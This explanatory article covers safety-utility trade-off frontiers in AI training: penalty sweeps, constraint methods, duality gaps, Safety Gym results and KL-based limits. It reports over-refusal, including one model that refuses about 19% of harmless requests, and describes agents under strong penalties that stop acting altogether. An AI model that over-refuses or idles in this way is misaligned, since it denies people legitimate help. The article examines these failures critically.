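# Safety-utility trade-off frontiers in AI training: how they are built, what their shape means, and where extra safety gets expensive

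## What a safety-utility frontier is

A safety-utility frontier is a curve that shows how much task performance a developer gives up to make an AI model safer. Developers train models both to do useful work and to avoid harm, for instance by refusing to help a user build a weapon. These aims often conflict. A model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones, or solve fewer mathematics problems. If a developer trains many versions of a model, scores each one for safety and usefulness, and plots the results, the best versions lie along the outer edge of the points. That edge is the frontier, and its slope at each point is the amount of usefulness lost per unit of safety gained.

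Economists and engineers call this kind of curve a Pareto frontier, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Most AI research on it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time.

### How developers change a model's behaviour

A language model is first pretrained to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the internet. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples to change how it behaves. Most safety training happens during fine-tuning.

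Much fine-tuning relies on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. The developer trains a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

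A model that changes too much in fine-tuning may lose abilities it had before. Developers therefore often tie it to a reference model, the starting model from which further training should not stray too far. They usually measure the straying with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p is the trained model, q is the reference model, and the sum runs over all possible outputs x. The divergence is zero when the two models give every output the same probability. If the reference model gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If further training moves the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, it rises to about 0.64.

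The reference model can also serve as a baseline for safety. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) measures how much worse a fine-tuned model does on safety examples than its reference model does. Some examples are hard for any model, and the comparison separates that difficulty from the damage caused by fine-tuning.

### The two scores

A safety score is the number a study uses to measure safety, and a utility score is the number it uses to measure task performance or helpfulness. These measures vary widely between studies. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) scores safety as the share of harmful prompts that a model withstood, averaged over three test sets that include jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), and utility as average accuracy on four tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test built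 around national security and public safety, plots how often released models comply with harmful requests against how often they refuse harmless ones, so neither axis measures ability at tasks such as mathematics.

Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, is the easiest way to get a safety score that looks good, because a model that refuses everything refuses every harmful request. The worst case in *ROK-FORTRESS* was Solar Open, a Korean model that seldom complied with harmful requests but refused about 19% of harmless ones. Training can produce the same pattern. In *Steer2Edit* (2026), fine-tuning a whole model on a small set of safety examples raised its refusal rate, but often by shifting its answers throughout, causing over-refusal and sharp drops in utility. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that training for utility can also erode safety, and argues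 for treating the two as separate criteria, each with its own measurement.

Any single score also leaves out detail. *Beyond Average Safety* proves that a model can stay within a limit on its average loss of safety and still get worse on a sizeable fraction of safety prompts.

### Six invented models

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains the same starting model six times. The training objective rewards good task performance and subtracts a penalty for unsafe answers, multiplied by a penalty strength λ. Only λ differs between the runs, and such a series of runs is called a sweep. The safety score is the percentage of harmful requests refused, and the utility score is the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

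| Penalty strength λ | Safety score | Utility score | Utility lost per safety point gained, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 | – |
| 0.2 | 75 | 79 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 76 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 91 | 70 | 1 |
| 5 | 94 | 60 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 95 | 45 | 15 |

The last column gives the exchange rate, which is the utility lost per unit of safety gained at a given place on the frontier. Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, the developer gains 15 points of safety and loses one point of utility, so the exchange rate is 1/15, or about 0.07. Between λ = 5 and λ = 20, the developer loses 15 points of utility per point of safety, more than 200 times as much.

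Diminishing returns to safety means that each further unit of utility given up adds less safety than the one before. The first point of utility given up added 15 points of safety, but in the last step each point given up added only about 0.07.

An average over the whole curve would hide all of this. From λ = 0 to λ = 20, the developer gains 35 points of safety and loses 35 points of utility, a harmless-looking average of one utility point lost per safety point gained. The "Utility Cost Ratio" that Cai and colleagues report is also an average of this kind. It divides the utility lost in safety training by the safety gained, and is set to zero if utility did not fall. Because it compares each trained model with the untrained one, it doesn't show how much utility would be lost for the next point of safety, which a developer who has already done some safety training needs to know.

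A model is dominated when another is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Suppose a seventh model, perhaps trained on poor data, has a safety score of 84 and a utility score of 72. The λ = 0.5 model dominates it, with scores of 85 and 76. The λ = 2 model does not, since its utility score is only 70, but one dominating model is enough. None of the original six dominates any other, because every gain in safety between them comes with a loss of utility.

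Dominated models occur in real experiments. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. In one run they trained all of the model's attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. In another they trained a random quarter of the heads.

| Version of Llama | Safety score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
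| Before safety training | 67.22 | 66.10 |
| All heads trained | 90.61 | 36.78 |
| Random quarter of heads trained | 94.43 | 57.81 |

The model with all heads trained is dominated because it lost 21 more points of utility than the model with a quarter of its heads trained and was also less safe. Most of the 29-point utility loss in the first two rows came from the training method, so comparing only those rows would overstate how much utility this model has to lose to gain 23 points of safety.

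The safety-utility frontier is the set of achievable models that no other achievable model dominates. A model on the frontier can gain safety only by losing utility, while a dominated model can improve on both scores at once. Nobody can train every possible model, so researchers plot the best of the models trained so far, and a better method can push the plotted curve outward. Suppose a new technique gave the invented developer a model that scored 92 on safety and 77 on utility. It would dominate the models at λ = 0.5 and λ = 2, and the apparent utility loss from reaching a safety score above 90 would fall from ten points to three.

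The operating point is the model that a developer actually trains or releases. It may lie on the frontier or below it. Which of the six models makes the best operating point depends on both the scores and how much weight the developer gives to safety.

Real frontiers need not curve smoothly like the invented one. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on agents, which are language models that use tools and take actions, trained with DPO in many configurations. Agents with higher safety scores tended to have lower helpfulness scores, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). On a straight frontier, the exchange rate is the same everywhere, so there are no diminishing returns. This fit is too loose to rule out some curvature, but it gives no reason to assume the steep final rise in the invented example. More surprisingly,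 training on both goals together only moved the agents to another point on the same line, even though the training data included examples that scored high on both, such as gathering information with tools and then offering the user clear options without acting.

### Where the idea comes from

Control engineers drew such curves long before anyone applied them to language models. In *Linear Controller Design*, Boyd and Barratt (1991) work through the example of a controller, a device that turns sensor readings into commands, as an autopilot does. It should neither swing far past its target nor drive its motors too hard. They call the boundary between achievable and unachievable designs the trade-off curve. When the curve is nearly straight, the engineer can improve one quantity only by giving up a good deal of the other. When it bends sharply, a design at the bend, or "knee", does almost as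 well on each quantity as a design that ignores the other. In the six-model example, the knee lies roughly between λ = 0.5 and λ = 2. Boyd and Barratt trace the idea to Pareto's treatise on economics and cite an article by the engineer Lotfi Zadeh as an early use in control.

In this literature, safety means robustness, which is a controller's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those the engineer planned for. In *Example of Exact Trade-Offs in Linear Controller Design*, Barratt and Boyd (1989) computed the trade-off between robustness and sensitivity to noise for a standard test system. The exact curve can be computed numerically for controllers of this type, so an engineer can tell when a combination of the two is impossible. Researchers on language models have no such method, so they train models and see which combinations result.

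In AI, the idea arrived under the name *alignment tax*, or safety tax, meaning the loss of capability that comes from making a model safer. Many writers use the phrase more broadly for any extra cost of alignment, which is getting an AI system to try to do what its developers intend. The earliest item on the reading list in the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry is a 2017 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment would add. Wiktionary's earliest example of the phrase is from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to LessWrong's *alignment tax* page, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if there is no tax, while at the maximum tax an aligned system loses all of its performance.

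Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured the tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They tested models of different sizes with and without a long prompt placed before each task, made up of 14 sample conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. On two sets of programming problems, the prompt made small models notably worse but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt imposed a small tax that hardly varied with model size. A prompt is a light intervention, and Askell and colleagues cautioned that more intensive ones might well reduce performance.

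By then, "tax" had come to mean several different things, which *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. Development taxes are the effort and money that go into alignment. Leike roughly guessed that for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained with RLHF, these came to 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3. Only the performance tax shows up on a safety-utility frontier, so two models can sit at the same point on the plot even if one took far more money and time to make.

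Leike also proposed measuring the performance tax as the extra computation an aligned model needs at the time of use to match the unaligned one. If a developer must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Converting benchmark points into the cost of computation this way makes taxes on different tasks comparable.

The tax can be negative, meaning that alignment training raises utility, and its sign can depend on which utility score is used. InstructGPT did worse than its starting model on some standard tests of question answering and translation, though OpenAI mostly reversed this loss by mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning. Yet people who compared answers to real user prompts preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the original had not been trained to help users.

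*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey by Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), lists these trade-offs among 18 basic unsolved problems, under the heading "Safety-Performance Trade-offs Are Poorly Understood". The survey avoids the term "alignment tax" because the term conflates safety with alignment and suggests that anyone who pays the tax will get alignment. It also points out that safety and performance each have many dimensions, so one model has many trade-offs. These may differ between a medical assistant for doctors and a general chatbot, or between a chatbot and an agent.

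Anwar and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the trade-offs are unavoidable. Image classifiers that resist deliberate manipulation have long been less accurate on ordinary images. The evidence for language models was less clear. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model's own judgements replace much of the human feedback, had improved both harmlessness and helpfulness over standard RLHF. Other researchers argued that real assurance of safety would require large sacrifices in performance. These views are compatible, because standard RLHF may have left models below the frontier. A better method could then raise both scores until models reached the frontier, where the trade-off begins.

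## How a sweep of penalties or limits traces the curve

A developer can trace a safety-utility frontier in two standard ways. The first is to train models to maximize the sum of utility and a weighted safety score, with a different weight for each model. The second is to train each model for the highest utility that still meets a minimum safety score, with a different minimum for each model. The two methods often give the same curve, but on some curves the first misses models that the second finds.

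### Penalties and limits

Write U for a model's utility score and S for its safety score, with higher numbers better on both. The weighted-sum method solves

maximise U + λS

for many values of the penalty strength λ. (Rewarding safety at rate λ has the same effect as charging for its absence at rate λ, hence "penalty".) The constraint method solves

maximise U subject to S ≥ s

for many values of the constraint limit s.

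If λ is above 0, no model dominates the one with the highest U + λS. A dominating model would score at least as high on both utility and safety and higher on at least one, so its sum would be higher too. At λ = 0, the sum ignores safety, so a safer model may tie with the winner on utility and therefore dominate it. Similarly, under the constraint method, several models above the limit may tie for the highest utility, and the developer must then take the safest of them.

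The penalty strength is also a price. Suppose the frontier is a smooth curve U = f(S), which falls as S rises. At the maximum of f(S) + λS the derivative is zero, so

f′(S) + λ = 0, which gives λ = −f′(S).

The right-hand side is the exchange rate at that point, meaning the utility lost per point of safety gained. Training keeps increasing safety while each extra point lowers utility by less than λ points, and stops where the loss reaches λ. With a finite set of models, the exchange rate changes in jumps, and λ falls between the rates on either side of the selected model. Among the six invented models, the step up to the one trained at λ = 2 lost 1 point of utility per point of safety, and the next step lost 3.3. Any λ between those two numbers would have selected the same model.

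This exchange rate depends on the units. A researcher who rescales safety from 0–100 to 0–1 must multiply λ by 100 to get the same model back, so a λ of 0.5 in one study can't be compared directly with a λ of 0.5 in another. λ also equals the exchange rate only for the scores inside the training objective. Developers usually train on a stand-in, such as a reward model's output, and plot something else, such as the share of harmful requests refused. In that case they have to read the exchange rate from the plot.

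The Lagrange multiplier, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, connects the two methods. For a given limit s, define

L = U + λ(S − s).

Since λs is a constant, the model that maximises L also maximises U + λS. In the constraint problem, the developer sets the limit, and λ is the value at which the maximising model just meets it, if such a value exists. This λ equals the utility the developer would lose by raising the limit one more unit. If the most useful model already meets the limit, λ is zero. A developer can therefore set either λ or the required level of safety and solve for the other.

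### Models that no penalty selects

Suppose a developer can train only three models, with (safety, utility) scores of A (0, 10), B (4, 4) and C (10, 0). None dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. The weighted sum U + λS is 10 for A, 4 + 4λ for B and 10λ for C.

| λ | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 5 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | A and C tie |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 20 | C |

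At penalty strength λ, B beats A only if 4 + 4λ > 10, which needs λ above 1.5, and beats C only if 4 + 4λ > 10λ, which needs λ below 2/3. No λ satisfies both conditions, so a sweep of penalties will never select B, however many values the developer tries. The single limit S ≥ 3 does select B, because A fails the limit and B has more utility than C.

A weighted sum misses B because B lies below the straight line from A to C, leaving a dent in the frontier. Maximising the sum amounts to lowering a straight line of fixed slope onto the points from above and taking the first one it touches. Whatever the slope, the line touches A or C before B.

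Straight stretches are nearly as hard to trace with a penalty. All the models on a straight stretch tie at a single value of λ, while any smaller λ picks the useful end and any larger λ picks the safe end. The tool-using agents in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* scored roughly along a straight line. On a frontier like that, a small change in penalty strength could move an agent from one end to the other, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that no agents exist in between.

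### When an average of two models will do

A developer who wants something between A and C may do better by mixing the two than by using B. Using A for 60% of requests and C for 40% gives an average safety of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 and an average utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This mix dominates B because it has the same safety score and two more points of utility. A half-and-half mix averages (5, 5) and beats B on both scores. If mixes count as achievable, the frontier is the straight line from A to C, and B lies below it.

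Whether mixes should count depends on the harm. Averaging is reasonable for small, frequent harms that add up, such as rude replies or minor factual slips. People care about the total in these cases, and the mix produces no more total harm than B does. A single model's safety score is usually already an average over test requests.

Retries can make the 60/40 mix less safe than B. Suppose the safety score is the number of harmful requests in ten that a model refuses, so A refuses none and C refuses all. An attacker who sends the same request to the mix five times reaches A at least once with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, so the mix's safety score against a persistent attacker is close to zero. If B always refuses the same four requests in ten, the attacker gains nothing by repeating them, and B's score stays at 4.

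A floor on every deployment also makes sense when one failure can do more damage than any number of good answers can make up for, or when each customer receives one fixed model. In the second case, a mix would give A to six customers in ten, and they would not benefit from the other four getting C. Such a floor rules out the mix, so the dent in the curve remains and the developer needs limits to find B.

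*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, lists several limits from earlier work that are stricter than a limit on the average. A developer can cap the probability that total harm exceeds some amount, cap the average harm over the worst few per cent of outcomes, or set a separate limit for every situation the system can be in. The first two allow few bad outcomes, and the third comes closest to a floor.

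### When penalties and limits give the same curve

A frontier has no dents if a single trained model can do whatever a mix of models can do. There is a theorem about this in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that maximise one reward while keeping others above fixed limits. Each reward is added up over time with a discount, so that an amount received t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1.

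For each λ, the highest value of L that any policy reaches is at least the best utility that meets the limit, because a policy that meets the limit has S − s ≥ 0 and so its L is at least its utility. The duality gap is the smallest difference between these two numbers across all values of λ. In the three-model example with the limit S ≥ 4, L equals 10 − 4λ for A, 4 for B and 6λ for C. The largest of the three is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 6. The best single model that meets the limit is B, with a utility of 4, so the gap is 2. If mixes count, the 60/40 mix meets the limit with a utility of 6 and the gap is zero.

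Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero in constrained reinforcement learning under three assumptions. Rewards must be bounded, at least one policy must meet every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), and the agent must be free to use any policy, including those that choose actions at random.

The proof generalizes the 60/40 argument. A policy's occupation measure is the discounted share of time the agent spends in each state-action pair. Every score is a weighted sum of those shares, so averaging two occupation measures averages the scores. Any such average is also known to be the occupation measure of some single policy. One policy can therefore achieve any scores on the line between those of two others, which makes the best utility a concave function of the limit. As a result, penalties and limits trace the same frontier.

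Nobody trains over all possible policies, so Paternain and colleagues also bounded the gap for neural networks. If a network can imitate any policy to within an error ε, the gap is at most

(B₀ + ‖λ*‖B) ε / (1 − γ),

where B₀ bounds the main reward, B bounds the constrained ones, and ‖λ*‖ is the total size of the multipliers for slightly tighter limits. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100. Expensive limits loosen the bound further, because they have large multipliers. Paternain and colleagues add that common networks often output only the mean of an action, and sometimes its variance, so they may not be flexible enough to qualify.

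Their test was a small grid where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, and the limit required the agent to avoid it with 99% probability. When the researchers solved each penalised problem exactly, the gap effectively vanished. When they replaced the exact solution with one step of ordinary training, the gap shrank more slowly and settled near zero. Coarser policies, which had to treat neighbouring squares alike, left larger gaps, and an agent with a very coarse policy never learned a successful route.

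The theorem also justifies a way of finding λ automatically. After each round of training, the developer updates

λ ← max(0, λ − η(S − s)),

where η is a small step size. The penalty rises while the agent falls short of the limit and falls once the agent exceeds it. This replaces a sweep over λ with a single run per limit.

Even when the gap is zero, training does not always produce a model that achieves the best utility. In the three-model example with the limit S ≥ 4, the update raises λ by 4η after each round with A and lowers it by 6η after each round with C. So λ stays near 1 and training switches between A and C, spending 60% of rounds on A. The average over rounds is the (4, 6) mix, but a developer who stops the run at any moment has either A or C.

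In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) showed that this happens even in simple tasks that meet the theorem's conditions. Their agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a third place. If both regions have a weight below 1, the agent returns to the third place as often as it can. If either has a weight above 1, the agent settles in the region with the larger weight and never leaves. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy ties, including the best one, which chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at each step. So no choice of weights makes the best policy the only optimal one, even though the duality gap is zero.

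Their remedy is to keep updating the multipliers after training, so that the deployed agent switches between policies as it runs. They proved that the long-run averages then meet the limits with probability 1 and that the main reward comes close to the best possible. In a demonstration of 1,000 rounds, the agent never spent a third of its time in the region in any one round, but the average over all rounds was exactly a third. Meeting the limits only on average is fine for a patrol robot, but not for a developer who needs every deployed model to be safe enough.

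### From training runs to a plotted curve

The developer first chooses the two axes, ideally before training anything, because the choice of score can decide which runs look good. Both scores should come from tests not used in training.

The developer next chooses the penalty strengths. Values that grow by a constant factor (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10) cover the range better than evenly spaced ones, because exchange rates on a curved frontier can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, as they did among the six invented models. Where two neighbouring runs land far apart, the developer adds values between them. If the gap remains however close the values are, the frontier probably has a dent or a straight stretch there, and the developer should switch to limits. Limits also spread the points evenly along the safety axis, which penalties rarely do.

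Each setting needs several runs with different random seeds. The seed determines the random parts of a run, such as the order of the training examples, and runs that differ only in their seed can end with different safety and utility scores. The developer averages the scores at each setting before removing the dominated settings, because removing dominated runs first would favour lucky ones.

How to join the remaining points depends on whether mixes of models are acceptable. If they are, straight lines work, because a mix of two models can reach the points between them. There may be no single model that does, so a more cautious choice is a staircase, which shows the most useful trained model that meets each limit and doesn't assume that anything between the trained models is achievable. Either way, the plot should show the uncertainty on both axes. One way to estimate it is to resample the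 seeds at each setting with replacement, rebuild the frontier, and repeat this many times to see how much the frontier moves.

Unless measurement error inflates the scores, the plotted curve lies on or below the true frontier. The proof about the weighted sum assumed that training finds the model with the highest U + λS, but it seldom does. Training adjusts millions or billions of parameters in small steps, and it can stall at a model that no small step improves or run out of data or computing time first. A strong penalty can also make learning harder, so that a run fails for reasons unrelated to any conflict between safety and usefulness. A steep fall in utility at high λ may therefore reflect the frontier, the training method, or both.

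A full sweep takes a lot of compute. Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, is a substitute that takes less. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, to put less weight on power as a value. They did this once by supervised fine-tuning on example answers and once by DPO, and saved six checkpoints from each run. One of their axes is the gain on the target value. The other is coupling, which measures how strongly the model's judgements on different values shifted together and should be low. Neither axis is a safety or utility score in the usual sense.

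| Checkpoint (training step) | DPO: gain | DPO: coupling | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.005 | 0.122 | −0.081 | 0.124 |
| 120 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| 160 | 0.103 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.121 |
| 240 | 0.125 | 0.131 | −0.028 | 0.124 |
| 280 | 0.105 | 0.134 | −0.013 | 0.099 |
| 348 | 0.109 | 0.158 | −0.008 | 0.128 |

Within the DPO run, no other checkpoint dominates those at steps 40, 120 and 240. Within the fine-tuning run, the same is true of steps 120 and 280. In both runs, another checkpoint dominates the final one, which a developer would normally keep. Pooling the two runs also removes DPO at step 40 from the frontier, because fine-tuning at step 120 beats it on both measures.

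I would not rely heavily on the exact list. The DPO checkpoints at steps 120 and 240 differ by only 0.005 on each axis, while the coupling scores in Chen and Shen's prompting experiments had standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02. A more basic limitation is that checkpoints differ in how long the model trained, not in how much weight the objective gave to each goal, so they trace the path of one run. That path may pass close to the frontier or stay well below it. A checkpoint that dominates the final model is still worth having, and looking for one takes almost no work.

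### Limits in practice: Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated robot tasks for measuring how well agents learn under safety constraints, and it provided an early large comparison of constrained training methods. Three robots (a simple point, a car and a four-legged walker called Doggo) move to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding things such as danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. Each step with an unsafe contact counts as one violation.

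Ray and colleagues, who built the suite, argued for limits over fixed penalties. A designer usually knows how much danger is tolerable but cannot work out in advance which penalty λ will produce it. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also argued that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which less contact with hazards no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. Unlike a fixed penalty, a limit can express this saturation point.

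Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, had argued for penalties instead when the designer cannot list what the agent must avoid. A hard limit against irreversible actions would stop an agent from making an omelette, however much anyone wanted one, because breaking eggs is irreversible. A penalty of the right size would allow the omelette but still stop the agent from smashing a vase to save a few steps. The two arguments are compatible. Designers can use a limit when they know how much harm is tolerable, and a penalty when they know roughly what avoiding the harm is worth.

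Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 on the average cost per 1,000-step episode. They compared PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignored the costs, with versions of each that adjusted a Lagrange multiplier during training. They also ran Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a relative of TRPO that computes a new penalty at every update. The results below are averages over 18 environments with three seeds each, scaled so that PPO's score is 1.

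| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO with adjusted multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO with adjusted multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The adjusted multipliers worked as intended, removing about 97% or more of the excess cost, but they reduced reward by roughly 70–76%. CPO missed the limit, so Ray and colleagues ranked it below both methods with adjusted multipliers, although it is an intermediate point on a plot of reward against cost. Moving from TRPO to CPO lost about 0.58 units of reward per unit of excess cost removed, and moving from CPO to TRPO with a multiplier lost about 0.79. This increase looks like diminishing returns to safety, but it is weak evidence about the shape of any frontier because it comes from comparing three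 algorithms at one limit.

Which algorithm dominates also depends on how safety is measured. TRPO with a multiplier beats PPO with a multiplier on both reward and excess cost when the final agents are compared. For agents that meet the limit, Ray and colleagues preferred to compare unsafe contacts over the whole of training. On that measure PPO with a multiplier was slightly safer, so neither algorithm dominates.

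The algorithms themselves probably caused much of the lost reward. TRPO with a multiplier kept 0.57 of the reward on the simple point robot but only 0.05 on Doggo, and PPO with a multiplier kept none on Doggo. Both algorithms had taught Doggo to walk without safety constraints. They probably failed to find a safe way for it to walk, though one may not exist in those environments, and Ray and colleagues called for better algorithms. Hazard density also mattered, with TRPO with a multiplier keeping 0.51 of the reward in the sparser environments and 0.15 in the dense ones.

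The benchmark tested only one fixed penalty, zero, so it did not settle the argument over fixed penalties. Ray and colleagues relied on earlier studies for the claim that fixed penalties go wrong in practice.

### A penalty sweep on side effects

Researchers have run fixed-penalty sweeps on the problem of side effects, which is the damage an agent does because nobody told it not to. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty that needs no list of forbidden effects. It compares each action with doing nothing, and asks how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue other, randomly generated goals. In a later form the agent's reward is

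R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

R is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could collect for random goal i after the given action in state s. The sum runs over n such goals. Wedging a crate into a corner changes many of these values and so gets a large penalty, while stepping aside and back gets a small one.

In the 2019 experiments, the agent moved around small grids, and reaching the target earned 1 point and ended the episode. Ending the episode also left the agent unable to pursue any other goal. Turner and colleagues had scaled the penalty for this loss to exactly λ, so the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. With λ very small, it began to push the crate into the corner. At the default of 0.67, it finished the task and left the crate movable. That outcome was best on both counts, so that grid had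 no trade-off to trace. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, since this order makes a developer less likely to deploy an agent that is too reckless.

A larger test used SafeLife, a game introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019). It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine whether cells on a grid live or die. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, but neither gains nor loses points for disturbing the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley used this score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect only green cells. In a SafeLife sweep, λ therefore multiplies a training penalty that differs from the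 score on the safety axis, so the slope of the plotted curve need not equal λ.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) gradually raised the penalty weight λ during each run and tried four final values: 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. At 0.1, the agent earned 98% as much reward as an agent trained by PPO without a penalty, and caused just over half the side effects. At 0.5, it became more cautious. As the final value rose further, the agent stopped moving altogether.

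The first cut in side effects therefore sacrificed very little task performance, and the useful range of λ was narrow. However, four widely spaced values reveal little about the curve between them, and the collapse may not show where the frontier lies. Turner and colleagues explain that if λ is too large, the agent has no time to adapt its behaviour and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. Increasing λ more slowly might have produced a cautious agent that could still do the task. The size of the safety gain is also uncertain. In the paper's main comparison, which used the same default settings on the same type of task, side effects were only 28% of PPO's, and performance varied with the randomly generated levels.

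On a task where new cells kept appearing at random, the penalised agent earned 111% of PPO's reward with 39% of its side effects. The plain PPO agent was therefore well below the frontier, and the safety penalty moved it closer. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues replied that this may be true of the best possible policies but not of the ones that training finds. On another task, with more green cells to avoid, the penalised agent caused 63% of PPO's side effects but earned less reward.

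### Constrained training since 2025

Akhil Agnihotri's *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* later applied the constraint method to language models. Its algorithm, MOPO, maximises one objective while holding the others above adjustable thresholds, and it scales to models with billions of parameters. Varying the harmlessness threshold traces an empirical frontier, as varying s does in the formula above. Agnihotri also notes that methods based on penalties or multipliers often meet their constraints only weakly or oscillate, as the run that flips between A and C does.

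*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses Turner's side-effect penalty without requiring developers to choose λ by hand. It adjusts λ while the agent runs, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that set a threshold from the record of past errors. This guarantees a bound on the long-run rate of bad outcomes, and the guarantee holds for a finite number of decisions. A developer can then choose a tolerable rate and let the method set the penalty. The guarantee still permits individual bad outcomes, so it suits harms that a developer is willing to judge by their average rate.

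## Limits on how far training may move a model

Many developers use closeness to a trusted reference model as a stand-in for safety. They have already tested the reference model, so a new model that gives similar answers should produce few surprises. Closeness also guards against errors in the reward model, which is trained on answers like the reference model's and may badly misjudge very different ones. The safety axis is then the KL divergence from the reference model, where lower values count as safer, and the utility axis is the average reward. If rewards follow a normal distribution, this frontier has an exact formula.

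### The square-root law

Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives response y to a prompt, π(y) the same probability for the trained model, and r(y) the reward. RLHF usually maximises

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π means the average over the trained model's responses. A larger penalty strength β keeps the model closer to the reference.

To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^{r(y)/β} / Z,

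where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. With this in place of r, the objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice is π = π*. The best model therefore multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with that response's reward. Mroueh (2024) notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that a fixed limit on the divergence leads to a solution of the same form, with β as the Lagrange multiplier.

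Now suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses are normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying a normal curve by e^{r/β} and rescaling it gives another normal curve of the same width, centred at μ + σ²/β. The average reward therefore rises by G = σ²/β. The KL divergence between two normal curves of equal width is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², so

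K = σ²/(2β²) and G = σ√(2K).

Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. The slope of the curve is

dG/dK = σ/√(2K) = β,

so β is the exchange rate between reward and closeness, just as λ was the exchange rate between utility and safety. With σ = 1:

| Divergence K | Reward gain G | Slope (= β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.25 |

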